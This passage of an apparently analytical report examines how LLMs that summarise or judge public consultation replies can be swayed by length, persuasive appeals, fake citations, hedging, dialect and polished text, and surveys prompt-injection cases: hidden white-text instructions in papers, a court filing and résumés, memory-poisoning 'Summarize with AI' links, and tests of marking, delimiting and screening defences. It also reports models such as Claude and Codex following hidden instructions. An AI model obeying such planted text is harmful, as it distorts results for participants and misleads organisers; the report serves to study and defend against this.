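The size of the effect could be very different in a consultation. Both experiments used exact copies, but people who repeat themselves usually change the wording. The experiments also forced the models to choose between two answers, whereas a consultation summary can report conflicting opinions. Finally, the models had no opportunity to reason step by step, which might have helped them notice that the second copy contained nothing new.

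*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) reports that the boundaries between records also change how much influence the evidence has on a model. An online form with ten text boxes might export one person's answers as ten records, which could make that person look like ten participants. The paper proposes grouping the records before the model reads them, so that a copy adds no weight, whichever model writes the answer. Unlike training, this does not rely on the model to discount repetition, but someone still has to decide which records belong together.

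### Word limits, digests and corrected scores

A word limit reduces the imbalance before the submissions reach the model. If no submission can be more than three times the usual length, one long submission among 100 can make up at most 3/102 of the text, or about 3%, instead of 9%. The limit doesn't correct a judge's bias toward 300-word submissions over 100-word ones.

A word limit most disadvantages people who have several distinct points to make. Someone with ten points and 300 words has 30 words for each, which is rarely enough to describe evidence. A professional drafter can probably fit more into that space than someone writing in a second language, so the limit may make length less of an advantage but drafting skill more of one. A separate limit for each question would help people whose points fall under different questions. A department could also accept evidence in an annex and process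 it separately.

Equal-length digests limit length after people have submitted. The forms that Cunningham and colleagues used in hierarchical summarisation are close to such digests, because they reduce every speech to the same few fields and two or three quotations. A form like this would keep almost all of a one-line reply but drop most of a three-page submission, and the author would have no say in what the model left out. A fairer digest could grow with the number of distinct points in the submission. People would then gain nothing by repeating a point, though a careful writer could still present one reason as five.

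Judges can favour more detailed answers even when the answers are equal in length. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studied models that judge answers to questions about images. The judges agreed with people much more often when people had preferred the more informative answer than when they had preferred the less informative one. After the researchers equalised the lengths, this gap fell from 59.0 to 44.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one example, a judge chose an answer that gave a made-up name for a park over one that correctly said the name was not visible. GPT-4o also classified which answers were more informative, so its own gap may be overstated. Still, a submission with a precise but false figure might do well in a comparison even if every submission had the same length.

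Length-controlled scoring leaves the submissions intact, but it is difficult to apply to a consultation. In AlpacaEval, each chatbot answers many questions at different lengths, which helps the regression separate length from quality, whereas each person in a consultation writes only one text. If a long submission keeps winning, a high score with no length effect fits the verdicts exactly as well as a lower score with a strong length effect, and more comparisons between the same texts cannot show which is right. The order term doesn't have this problem, because a department can compare the same two texts in both orders.

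A department could instead estimate the judge's preference from padded copies, as Soumik did. If Llama declared no ties, its score of +0.44 means it chose the expanded text 72% of the time. That corresponds to a length term of ln(0.72/0.28), or 0.94, which the department could subtract whenever one text is 2.8 times as long as the other. The correction would be fair only if the judge's bonus for length were the same whether the extra words were evidence or padding. If the bonus were smaller for evidence, the correction would remove credit that people had earned by adding evidence.

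## Authority, confidence and polish in the writing

Two submissions can make the same points at the same length but differ in authority, confidence and polish. One might cite a professor, state its view without hedging and read like a consultant's report, while the other opens with "I'm no expert, but" and has spelling mistakes. Most experiments on these differences use LLM judges that grade answers to questions, so their results apply more directly to systems that score or compare submissions than to systems that summarise them.

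### Persuasive sentences in wrong solutions

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested whether a writer can persuade an LLM judge to give a higher mark. They took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks, had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors, and had people check the results. Fourteen LLM judges then scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without added language that made one of seven kinds of persuasive appeal.

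The table covers four of the judges (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen 2.5) on the six benchmarks, which makes 24 cases per appeal. Percentages are relative to the original score, and the last column includes cases where the score fell.

| Appeal | Content of the added text | Cases with a higher score | Average gain in those cases | Average change in all 24 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
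| Consistency | The judge has approved such reasoning before | 22 | 3.6% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | The writer's effort deserves a fair return | 23 | 2.3% | +2.2% |
| Identity | A judge that values logic will agree | 20 | 2.3% | +1.8% |
| Authority | An expert has checked the solution | 18 | 2.5% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | The judge is expert enough to see the merit | 16 | 1.2% | +0.4% |
| Majority | Most people agree with the solution | 11 | 1.4% | −0.7% |
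| Pity | The writer worked in difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.9% | −1.0% |

The gains in successful cases overstate how well the weaker appeals work. Appeals to pity lowered the score in 17 of 24 cases. On every benchmark, GPT-4o gave lower scores, by 2.6% to 6.5%, to solutions that included a claim that most people agreed. Added length can't explain the gains from the other appeals, because an appeal to pity also makes a solution longer.

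The largest gain, 8%, came from GPT-3.5-turbo on 40 competition questions, where an appeal to consistency raised the average score for wrong solutions from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5. The high score without the appeal is a bigger failure than the 0.31 increase.

Larger models were not reliably more resistant, and GPT-4o was more susceptible than GPT-4o mini. Combining appeals had a stronger effect. With the smaller Qwen model, an appeal to consistency alone raised scores by 1.6% to 3.4%, while appeals to consistency and identity together raised them by 5.8% to 10.6%. When this model compared solutions in pairs, an appeal to consistency raised the edited solutions' win rate from 36% to 42%, with most of the gain coming from ties.

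Telling the judge to ignore persuasion reduced the bias from some appeals, but not from appeals to identity or reciprocity. Asking it to reason step by step tended to increase the bias, because it often used the persuasive claims in its justification.

### From mathematics to opinions

Mathematics is well suited to testing the effect of form separately from content, because an error in a solution remains an error whoever has approved it. In a consultation, the same sentences can be relevant. "Most of our 4,000 members agree" is information about support for a position. A description of hardship is evidence when the subject is disability benefits, and a judge would be wrong to ignore it.

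As with display order, the effects could be larger on opinions, which contain no error for the judge to find. They could also be smaller, because several of the appeals are requests for a better mark, and a model that only sorts replies into "for" and "against" doesn't give marks. The 8% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for consultations.

### Citations, credentials and emotion

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CALM, a framework that measures twelve biases in LLM judges. In the test for authority bias, a model adds an invented reference, such as a book with an author and page number, to one of two answers. The *robustness rate* is the share of verdicts that stay the same after this edit. CALM also reruns the unedited comparison to measure how often verdicts change without any edit.

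Another CALM test rewrites an answer in an emotional tone. The last two columns show how much each edit reduced the share of verdicts that stayed the same, compared with a rerun.

| Judge | Same verdict on a rerun | Same verdict after a fake citation | Drop from the citation, in points | Drop from emotional tone, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 | 29.9 |
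| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 | 34.3 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 | 29.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 | 33.7 |

GPT-4-Turbo changed 15% of its verdicts after the fake citation, but also changed 14% when rerun with no changes. The citation test used 150 pairs and the reruns used 439, so small drops in the robustness rate may be due to chance. The rate also doesn't show which answer the changed verdicts favored. Ye and colleagues do describe a judge that openly preferred answers with citations, even fake ones, and they found that invented books and quotations had more influence than invented web addresses.

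Emotional tone had a larger effect than the fake citation on five of the six judges, though the two tests used different sets of answers. The judges tended to avoid emotional answers, especially fearful ones. Some of this may be reasonable, since emotional language is out of place in an answer about arithmetic. In a consultation, however, the people who express fear may be those with the most to lose.

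The judges in CALM are old models. Two newer studies exist, but they tested how models answer questions rather than how they judge. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) gave 11 open models exam questions, each followed by one line that named a person and the answer that person believed was right. On one set of medical questions, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.3% without a hint. A wrong hint from a first-year medical student lowered its score by 1.9 percentage points, and one from a board-certified physician lowered it by 35.6. But the study took each answer directly from the probabilities of the answer letters, so the models could not work through the question first. It is also reasonable for a model to favor a physician's answer over a student's when it can't answer the question itself.

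A publication's prestige mattered much less. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims, with real and invented citations. Adding any citation made the models hallucinate, or make up content, more often. The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 points, when an invented citation accompanied a true claim. The venue's prestige and the author's demographics made almost no difference, and legal claims were less affected than others. If judges react similarly, an obscure reference would help a submitter about as much as a famous one.

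Human readers have some of the same weaknesses. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both LLM and human judges.

### Ordinary explanations

A submitter doesn't need rhetorical skill to mislead a judge, according to an October 2026 study of models that process images as well as text. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. They kept the answer fixed and changed only the accompanying explanation, using 41 techniques for the persuasive ones.

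| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The judges became more willing to accept every answer. Cai and colleagues separate this from a change in their ability to tell right from wrong, using two measures from signal detection theory:

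$$d' = z(w) - z(r), \qquad c = \frac{z(w) + z(r)}{2}$$

Here *w* is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, *r* is the share of correct answers that it rejects, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d′* means the judge better distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones, and a lower *c* means it is more willing to accept answers. For the averages in the table, a plain justification raises *d′* only from 0.54 to 0.61 but lowers *c* from −0.46 to −0.84.

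Three models rated how rhetorical each explanation was, and across the 41 techniques these ratings did not correlate with how much the explanations lowered the judges' rejection of wrong answers. Threats, rated the most rhetorical, lowered it by 15.2 points, and dense information, rated the least, lowered it by 14.4. Empty text in the form of an explanation made judges slightly more likely to reject an answer, and an explanation borrowed from a different question made them much more likely to. The explanations that misled the judges gave a specific reason that fitted the answer.

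Consultations also ask people to give reasons that fit their positions, so a judge should give credit for such reasons, but it may give false ones the same credit. The judges themselves answered only 52% of the main questions correctly, so they often had little knowledge to check an explanation against. The effect was smaller on easy questions, which the judges got right 93% of the time. Persuasion lowered their rejection of wrong answers to these questions from 84% to 77%.

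Two recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did better, rejecting more wrong answers when those answers came with an explanation than when they didn't. But explanations misled Luna on a second set of images.

### Hedged and confident wording

People who are unsure often say so, and an LLM judge can mark their answers down for it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "very confidently" to answers without changing the facts. The judges had a reference answer and only needed to decide whether each answer was correct.

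GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of the correct answers from one model when the wording was plain, 91.2% when it was confident and 73.7% when it was hedged. Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% with plain wording to 47.8% with hedges, while GPT-4-Turbo's hardly changed. Human judges were correct about 87% of the time with all three wordings.

Hedging could also reverse a judge's preference. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added hedges only to GPT-4o's answers, this share fell to 22.8%. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

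Plain statements did slightly better than confident ones in these tests. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) instead found an advantage for assertive phrasing, but its size depended on the judging prompt. More confident wording shifted the verdict probabilities by 4 to 11 percentage points under a baseline prompt, 0 to 2 points under a second prompt and 8 to 14 points under a third. A department may therefore be able to remove much of this effect by changing its prompt, though it would have to test the new prompt on its own material.

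A hedge in a consultation reply can be part of what the respondent means. Someone who thinks a rule "might" help holds a weaker position than someone who is sure it will, and a good summary would preserve the difference. Treating doubt as a sign of poor quality is a mistake, and it would most disadvantage people with unusual views if, as Zhu and colleagues suggest, they hedge more often.

### Text that a model wrote or polished

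*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 human-written machine-learning papers with papers that a system based on DeepSeek models wrote from the same keywords. The system predicted its experimental results instead of running experiments. A DeepSeek reviewer nevertheless scored the model-written paper higher in 66% of the pairs and the human-written one higher in 26%. Reviewers based on GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 also tended to score the model-written papers higher, so favouritism towards the same model family can't fully explain the result.

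Human annotators, by contrast, preferred the human paper in 56.7% of their judgments and the model-written one in 33.3%. However, they saw only 15 pairs, which Li and colleagues had chosen for having the largest differences in the reviewer's scores.

Whole papers differ in content as well as style. In a cleaner test, a model rephrased human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while preserving their content. When it had rephrased 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 on a ten-point scale. The gain is small, but the acceptance threshold was 6, so it could get a borderline paper accepted.

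Li and colleagues link the preference to features such as a more varied vocabulary. Distinct words made up 43% of the text in model-written papers and 26% in human ones. Part of this gap may reflect length, because the model-written papers were shorter and short texts repeat fewer words.

The reviewer also seemed biased against criticism. Human papers scored lower when their abstracts contained more negative keywords, of the kind common in work on risks, bias or limitations, but model-written papers with more of these keywords scored higher, perhaps because their tone stayed positive. These are correlations, and papers on critical topics may differ in other ways. A model with this bias would be a poor judge for a consultation, where many people write to object.

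The preference for model-written text extends beyond research papers. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024, published in the journal PNAS in 2025), models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products and papers, and mostly picked the ones GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written.

### Language and dialect

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested seven judges, including GPT-5.1, on exam questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages. Each comparison paired a right answer with a wrong one, and the researchers instructed the judge to ignore the language. They measured the preference for English by subtracting the judge's accuracy when the other language's answer was right from its accuracy when the English answer was right. For example, a judge that is right 90% of the time when the English answer is correct and 70% when the Yoruba answer is correct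 would have a preference of 20 points.

Most judges preferred English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in another language, their preferences varied. Aya Expanse, a model designed for many languages, almost always preferred answers in English, while M-Prometheus almost always preferred answers in the language of the question.

Even when both answers were in the same language, judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The gaps were smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology, business and economics, which are closer to the topics of most consultations. Zhou and colleagues tested whether unfamiliarity explained the preference, using *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. Perplexity explained only part of the preference, and least for languages such as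 Yoruba. Language also had some effect on the summaries of European Parliament debates, though less than speaking order did.

Models can also penalise some varieties of English. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) paired 2,019 tweets in African-American English with versions in standard American English that had the same meaning. Three models rated the tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. They gave the standard versions higher ratings for positive traits and lower ones for negative traits.

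The gap in ratings between the two versions was usually larger when both appeared in the same prompt. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size was 52% higher than when it rated each tweet alone. Naming the dialects in a side-by-side prompt widened the gap further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Kondapally and colleagues also trained a Llama model to give both versions the same ratings, but this reduced the gap for some traits and widened it for others.

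This is a reason to score submissions one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs. But the test may exaggerate the difference between the two methods, because the two tweets differed only in dialect. Two real submissions would also differ in content, which gives a judge something else to compare.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extends the finding to ten models and to Nigerian Pidgin. The models associated text in Pidgin and African-American English with more negative words about housing than they did standard English text with the same meaning. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), six models were more likely to continue African-American English text in standard English than in the original dialect. A summariser with the same tendency could "correct" the quotations that officials rely on to hear from people directly.

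### When some participants write with an assistant

Anyone can add a citation or claim that an expert agrees, and if everyone does, the advantage largely cancels out. But a penalty on dialect affects people who did nothing to manipulate the result. It also affects a whole group in the same way, so collecting more submissions doesn't average it out.

Some features lie between these cases because anyone can change them, but not always truthfully. Someone who isn't a nurse can claim to be one, and someone who is unsure can misreport their opinion by deleting "I'm not sure".

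A writing assistant turns part of the penalty into a choice. People who write in a dialect or a second language can ask a chatbot for standard English, and they may gain more from it than a lawyer would. Whether this makes the outcome fairer depends on who uses one. Suppose an assisted submission beats an unassisted one of equal substance 70% of the time, and all other comparisons are even:

| Share of participants with an assistant | Comparisons won by assisted submissions | Comparisons won by unassisted submissions |
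|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 48% |
| 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 52% | 32% |

The gap is always 20 points, but as assistants go from rare to common, their users' gain shrinks from large to almost nothing, and the loss for people without one grows from small to heavy. In a consultation about AI, some of the people without one will have avoided chatbots because they distrust them, so the aggregator would be marking down one side of the debate.

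An assistant can also change what people say. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) measured the stance of online posts before and after models improved them. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, the edited posts were on average more favourable to every topic except atheism, to which they were less favourable. The bias on abortion weakened and even reversed when a more conservative prefix came before the request. If thousands of participants used the same assistant, their submissions could all shift in one direction before they reached the aggregator. The aggregator would then report opinions that people did not quite hold, even if it ignored form. A department that had a model rewrite all submissions in one style would run the same risk.

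## Instructions to the model placed inside a submission

A submitter can try to change the aggregator's task by putting instructions in a submission, such as telling the model to leave out opposing views. *Prompt injection* occurs when the model treats text in the material it is processing as an instruction. Citing experts, writing confidently, or padding and polishing the text may make one submission look stronger, but the model still weighs it against the others. A successful injection can determine what the model writes about all of them.

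### One stream of text

A language model receives the organiser's instructions and the participants' submissions as one sequence of tokens. This differs from a program that counts ballots, which keeps its rules in code that nothing written on a ballot can change. Developers can mark where the instructions and submissions begin and train the model to give the instructions priority, but this separation is learned and can fail. Padolsey points out that any word in the material may affect how the model applies its instructions. He adds that models are getting better at keeping to their roles, but considers the problem an unavoidable part of their architecture.

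Consultation replies are full of sentences phrased as orders, so the model can't disregard them all. "Withdraw this proposal" is an order to the government, and a good summary should report it. "Please record my objection" is a reasonable request to whoever reads the reply. Flattery and appeals to authority may be manipulative, but they don't change the model's task of reporting opinions. Commands about how to treat other people's submissions or what to conclude are unacceptable.

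Some submissions imitate the structure of the prompt or the report instead of giving the model a direct order. A submission might contain a fake end to the replies and a fake opening of the summary, to get the model to continue from there. An honest submitter could do something similar by accident, by pasting in a document with its own headings and conclusions.

### Hidden instructions in peer review

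The best-documented cases come from academic publishing, where some reviewers paste papers into chatbots. Jacobs, in *Researchers are hiding prompts in academic papers to manipulate AI peer review*, writes that the news organisation Nikkei reported concealed instructions in papers from 14 institutions in eight countries in July 2025. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) sorted 18 such manuscripts by type of instruction. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three gave the model an outline of strengths to praise. Authors hid the instructions in white or very small text, which people overlook but software extracts normally.

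Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* reports that one co-author defended the practice as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Lin replied that the instructions consistently served the authors' own interests. An author who only wanted to expose such reviewers could have asked the model to include an odd phrase in the review instead of praise.

It is unclear whether the instructions had much effect. *Publish to Perish* (2025) added an instruction to several papers and had GPT-4o review them five times. The model ignored the part asking it not to mention weaknesses. Its reviews were positive, but they were just as positive without the instruction.

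Conferences treated the attempt as an offence whether or not it worked. In a 2025 statement that Willison (2025) quotes, ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, declared hidden requests for a favourable review to be misconduct. Although ICML had already forbidden its reviewers to write reviews with language models, it compared authors who hide such requests to someone offering a bribe to an official who is not allowed to take one. ICLR, another conference, adopted a similar rule for 2026.

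ICML then used the same technique to catch reviewers. For the 2026 conference, the organisers hid an instruction in every paper to include in the review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that this exposed 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use language models. The conference rejected 497 papers connected to those reviewers. The organisers of NeurIPS also planted hidden text, and had to tell reviewers who noticed it not to penalise the papers, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*.

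### Companies, courts and consultations

Ordinary businesses use similar methods. *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes more than 50 prompts from 31 companies, which Microsoft's security researchers found over 60 days. The companies had put the prompts in links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, and clicking one opened the user's AI assistant with the prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

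These prompts were meant to alter the assistant's memory, and so its later recommendations, not the summary itself. This version of the attack would not work on an aggregator that keeps no memory between consultations. Microsoft also found that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Every company involved was a legitimate business, and free tools make the links easy to produce. Schneier (2026), in *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, compares the practice to search-engine optimisation and expects it to become a big business. Companies that already pay to influence search results might do the same for a consultation on their industry.

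The closest case in an official procedure is from a Connecticut court, where a man representing himself hid instructions in white 3-point type throughout a filing, telling any AI model to agree with him, as 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports. The court sanctioned him, according to LawFuel's *Is This Hidden AI Prompt a New Problem for Lawyers?* (2026). In hiring, a May 2026 study cited by Search Engine Journal found hidden instructions in roughly 1% of 196,682 résumés.

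As of early December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of such a command in a public consultation. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because departments use models precisely because they can't read every reply closely. Plain-text forms remove text colour, so a command in white lettering would become visible to anyone who read the reply, but attached documents can still hide text.

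The best-known recent interference with a UK consultation used false votes rather than instructions to a model. According to a University of Edinburgh study, the government classified 76% of the 118,756 responses to a 2023 consultation on vaping as fraudulent. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) relies on a newspaper report for its account of the study. Almost all the bots targeted multiple-choice questions, so they would have distorted the totals even if no language model had read the replies.

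DSIT's record for Consult does not list instructions inside responses as a risk, but it predates the tool's full release. The UK government guidance *Prompt Risks* warns that internal systems are vulnerable as well as public chatbots. In Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report*, one member of the public on a panel about Consult also raised the issue, naming "model manipulation" among the top risks that the developers had not done enough to reduce.

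### How often models follow the text

Models differ widely in how easily a hidden instruction sways them. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had 12 models review 898 machine-learning papers with and without a hidden request for a positive review. They altered the font so that people saw a harmless notice where software read the instruction. Among papers that originally scored below 8 out of 10, Gemini 3 Flash gave a higher score in about three quarters of cases when the instruction was present, while GPT-5.4 did so in only 9.5%. Even the lower figure may overstate the effect, because scores can vary when a model reviews the same paper again, and the study does not subtract that variation.

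The instruction worked best at the end of a paper, where it raised 91% of Gemini 3 Flash's low scores in one set of papers. If summarisers react similarly, an instruction in the last submission of a flat prompt may be more dangerous than one in the middle.

The organisers of ICML saw much higher rates in their tests, where most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. But the instruction asked for two harmless phrases, which a model can include while still writing an honest review. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a similar result from November 2026. Howard gave the AI assistants Claude and Codex an algebra quiz with five visible questions and a sixth that only software could read. Both noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway. This was a single quiz, and an extra problem is easy to mistake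 for part of the assignment. Still, the two results suggest that models may be more likely to follow a small request that fits the task than a demand to abandon it.

Gudiño, Zambrano and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to a consultation in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. They took opinions on policy questions from UK groups of about five people, replaced one opinion in each prompt with an injected text, and had seven mostly small models write consensus statements. A classifier labelled each statement as agreeing with the proposal, disagreeing or ambiguous. Injected texts in favour of a proposal turned 79% of ambiguous statements and 58% of disagreeing ones into agreement. Evenly divided groups were therefore the most vulnerable to injection. Direct commands and claims that no consensus was possible changed the result more often than false authority, emotional appeals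 or invented statistics.

These figures include changes that the injected text did not cause. With no defence, the label changed in 57.9% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B. When Gudiño and colleagues used a second model to screen the opinions, it removed 99.3% of the injected texts, but the label still changed in 47.7% of cases. Deleted text can't influence the model, so most of these changes must have another cause. The injected text had replaced a real person's opinion, and losing one opinion in five can change a group's majority. The study also counts ordinary variation between runs as misalignment.

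On this reading, the injected text made the result change only about ten percentage points more often. It may have had more effect on the direction of the changes, because a command can steer a result that would have changed anyway.

### Marking, training and screening

Training a model to rank the organiser's instructions above anything in the submissions works better than it first appears. It lowered the rate for Llama to 46 to 47%, about as low as when screening deleted the injected text altogether. Gudiño and colleagues reached 20.2% by screening the submissions, converting each opinion into a stance with a list of reasons, and training the model to tally the stances before writing. Much of that improvement probably came from better counting rather than better protection against commands.

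*Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots* (Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano, 2026) compares defences for an assistant that summarises and sorts applications for public aid. It tests four models from 2026 with 600 attacks per defence. *Marking* inserts a signal throughout the applicant's text to show that it is untrusted. *Delimiting* encloses the text and tells the model that instructions outside it take priority. *Screening* removes suspicious passages before the model reads them.

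| Defence | All attacks that succeeded | Attacks that sent the file to the wrong place | Attacks that falsified the summary | Honest files processed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 38% | 8% | 80.5% |
| Marking | 11.5% | 33% | 3% | 59.0% |
| Delimiting | 10.8% | 26% | 6% | 78.0% |
| Screening | 5.3% | 2% | 8% | 80.5% |
| All three | 2.3% | 2% | 5% | 59.0% |

The combined defence stopped the most attacks, but the models handled far fewer honest files correctly because the marks made the text harder to process. Screening alone gave most of the protection with no measurable harm to honest applicants.

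None of the defences clearly reduced falsified summaries. The differences in that column are small enough to be chance, and Cisneros-González and colleagues treat the success rates as upper limits. The successful attacks mostly gave a plausible false figure, such as a lower income, and contained no command for a filter to find. With their assistant, someone could at least check the figure against an official form. There is usually no such record for checking a claim like "our members lost 40% of their income" in a consultation reply.

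Screening could also remove honest submissions. The screening model used by Gudiño and colleagues flagged none of the genuine opinions, but those were short answers to simple questions. A reply to a consultation on AI might quote a malicious prompt to warn about it, and a filter that deleted the whole reply would remove a legitimate concern. Attackers can also study a published filter and word their instructions to evade it, but none of these tests measured this.

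### What isolation limits

Processing each submission in a separate prompt doesn't make the model less likely to follow a command, but it limits the damage. Suppose four of 400 replies contain a command, the same 1% share as in the résumé study, and the model has an independent 15.8% chance of following each one. In a flat prompt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.842⁴, or about 50%, and a single success could distort the whole summary. If the model labels each reply separately, the commands will make an average of 0.6 of the 400 labels wrong. With the combined defence, the chance for the flat prompt falls to 9%. The real probabilities could be quite different, because the municipal tests gave the models one case file at a time.

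A submitter also has little to gain from a successful command when the model only labels stances. The command can change the label on the submitter's own reply from "against" to "for", but writing "I support this" would do the same. A command is more useful when the model gives scores. Reviewers' chatbots usually process one paper at a time, and even then a hidden instruction can raise that paper's score. If a department scores replies separately and quotes the best ones, a command could get the submitter's reply quoted in the report.

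Isolation also works only if the command can't reach the next step. A short free-text summary might repeat the command, and the model that combines the summaries would then process it along with the other summaries. Using a label from a fixed list instead of a summary avoids this, because the label can't repeat the command.

Consult draws its list of themes from batches of responses, then labels each response separately. DSIT says the free text goes in unchanged, so a command in one response could affect the themes drawn from its whole batch. If the command kept a theme off the final list, Consult would not count that theme in any response unless a civil servant noticed the gap and added the theme.

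## How far one submitter or an organised group can move the result

The measurements of order, length and style show how a model's output shifts, but submitters mostly care whether their point reaches the people who decide. That depends on what submitters can change and how many others make the same point.

### Who controls which lever

| Lever | Who controls it | What they need to know to use it |
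|---|---|---|
| Wording and length | The submitter | Which wording and length this aggregator favours |
| Filing time | The submitter, if the organiser keeps the filing order | Whether the model favours early or late texts |
| Number of submissions | An organised group | How the organiser finds and merges duplicates |
| Order and batching | The organiser | Nothing in advance, because they can compare results |
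| Prompt, model and choice of run | The organiser | Nothing in advance, because they can compare results |

A submitter files once and sees one result, perhaps months later, whereas the organiser can rerun a summary before publishing it. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, describes a similar problem for website owners who want AI search engines to cite them. They can't see which other pages the engine retrieved or how it ranked them, but they can repeat a search after each edit. A well-funded group could run similar tests by having a model write 400 mock replies, adding its own, and trying different wordings. How well these tests predicted the real result would depend on how closely the group guessed the department's model and prompt.

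Even rough knowledge of the system helps a submitter influence the result. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. A commenter who knows this has good reason to state a position plainly and little reason to write at length.

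The organiser of a consultation also seems able to move the result further than a submitter can. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave a model about 1,900 queries, most with five to ten documents each, and recorded the order in which its answer cited them. They then rewrote one document, for example in a more authoritative tone or with added statistics. With GPT-4o mini, rewriting led to a significantly earlier citation in only three of 54 combinations of method and subject, all of them in product recommendations. On debate questions, which are closest to a consultation, polishing the wording moved a document up by 0.32 places, which could be chance, and adding statistics moved it down by 0.80. Putting the document first in the prompt moved it up by 1.54.

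This comparison probably overstates the effect of position, because a model that works through its documents in order will cite the first one first. Wording had a larger effect in an earlier study by Aggarwal and colleagues, which Martinez reviews. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo five sources per question and measured each source's share of the answer, giving more weight to earlier passages. Adding quotations to one source raised its share from 19.3% to 27.2%, about one and a half times the average share of the other four. However, they did little to ensure that the added material was true.

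*Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker* (Evron and Schneier, 2025) describes how employees could influence the AI tools that write up their meetings by using phrases such as "key takeaway", repeating their points, speaking early and echoing the tool's headings. It cites evidence that models tend to give too much weight to sentences that sound like a summary and to material at the start or end. Some people may already be using these tactics, but the article gives no example from a real meeting. Its claim that attendees will use them is a prediction, although it ends as if the change were already under way.

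They also expect colleagues to disapprove of anyone who does this too obviously. Disapproval would restrain people less in a consultation, where participants rarely read each other's replies. A submitter could easily copy the headings from the department's last report.

### An exchange rate between form and supporters

The calculation that explained why order hardly affects common views can also express the value of better form as a number of supporters. If *k* people make a point, and each submission gets it into the summary with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

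$$P(\text{point appears}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Now let one person improve the form of their submission and raise its probability from *p* to *q*. The improved submission fails with probability 1 − *q*, and *m* ordinary ones all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. Setting these equal gives the exchange rate:

$$m = \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.4, *m* is about 2.3. The change of form is then worth 1.3 extra supporters. These probabilities are hypothetical, as are the results in the table:

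| People making the point | It appears if all submissions are ordinary | It appears if one is improved | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 20 |
| 2 | 36% | 52% | 16 |
| 5 | 67% | 75% | 8 |
| 10 | 89% | 92% | 3 |
| 20 | 98.8% | 99.1% | 0.3 |

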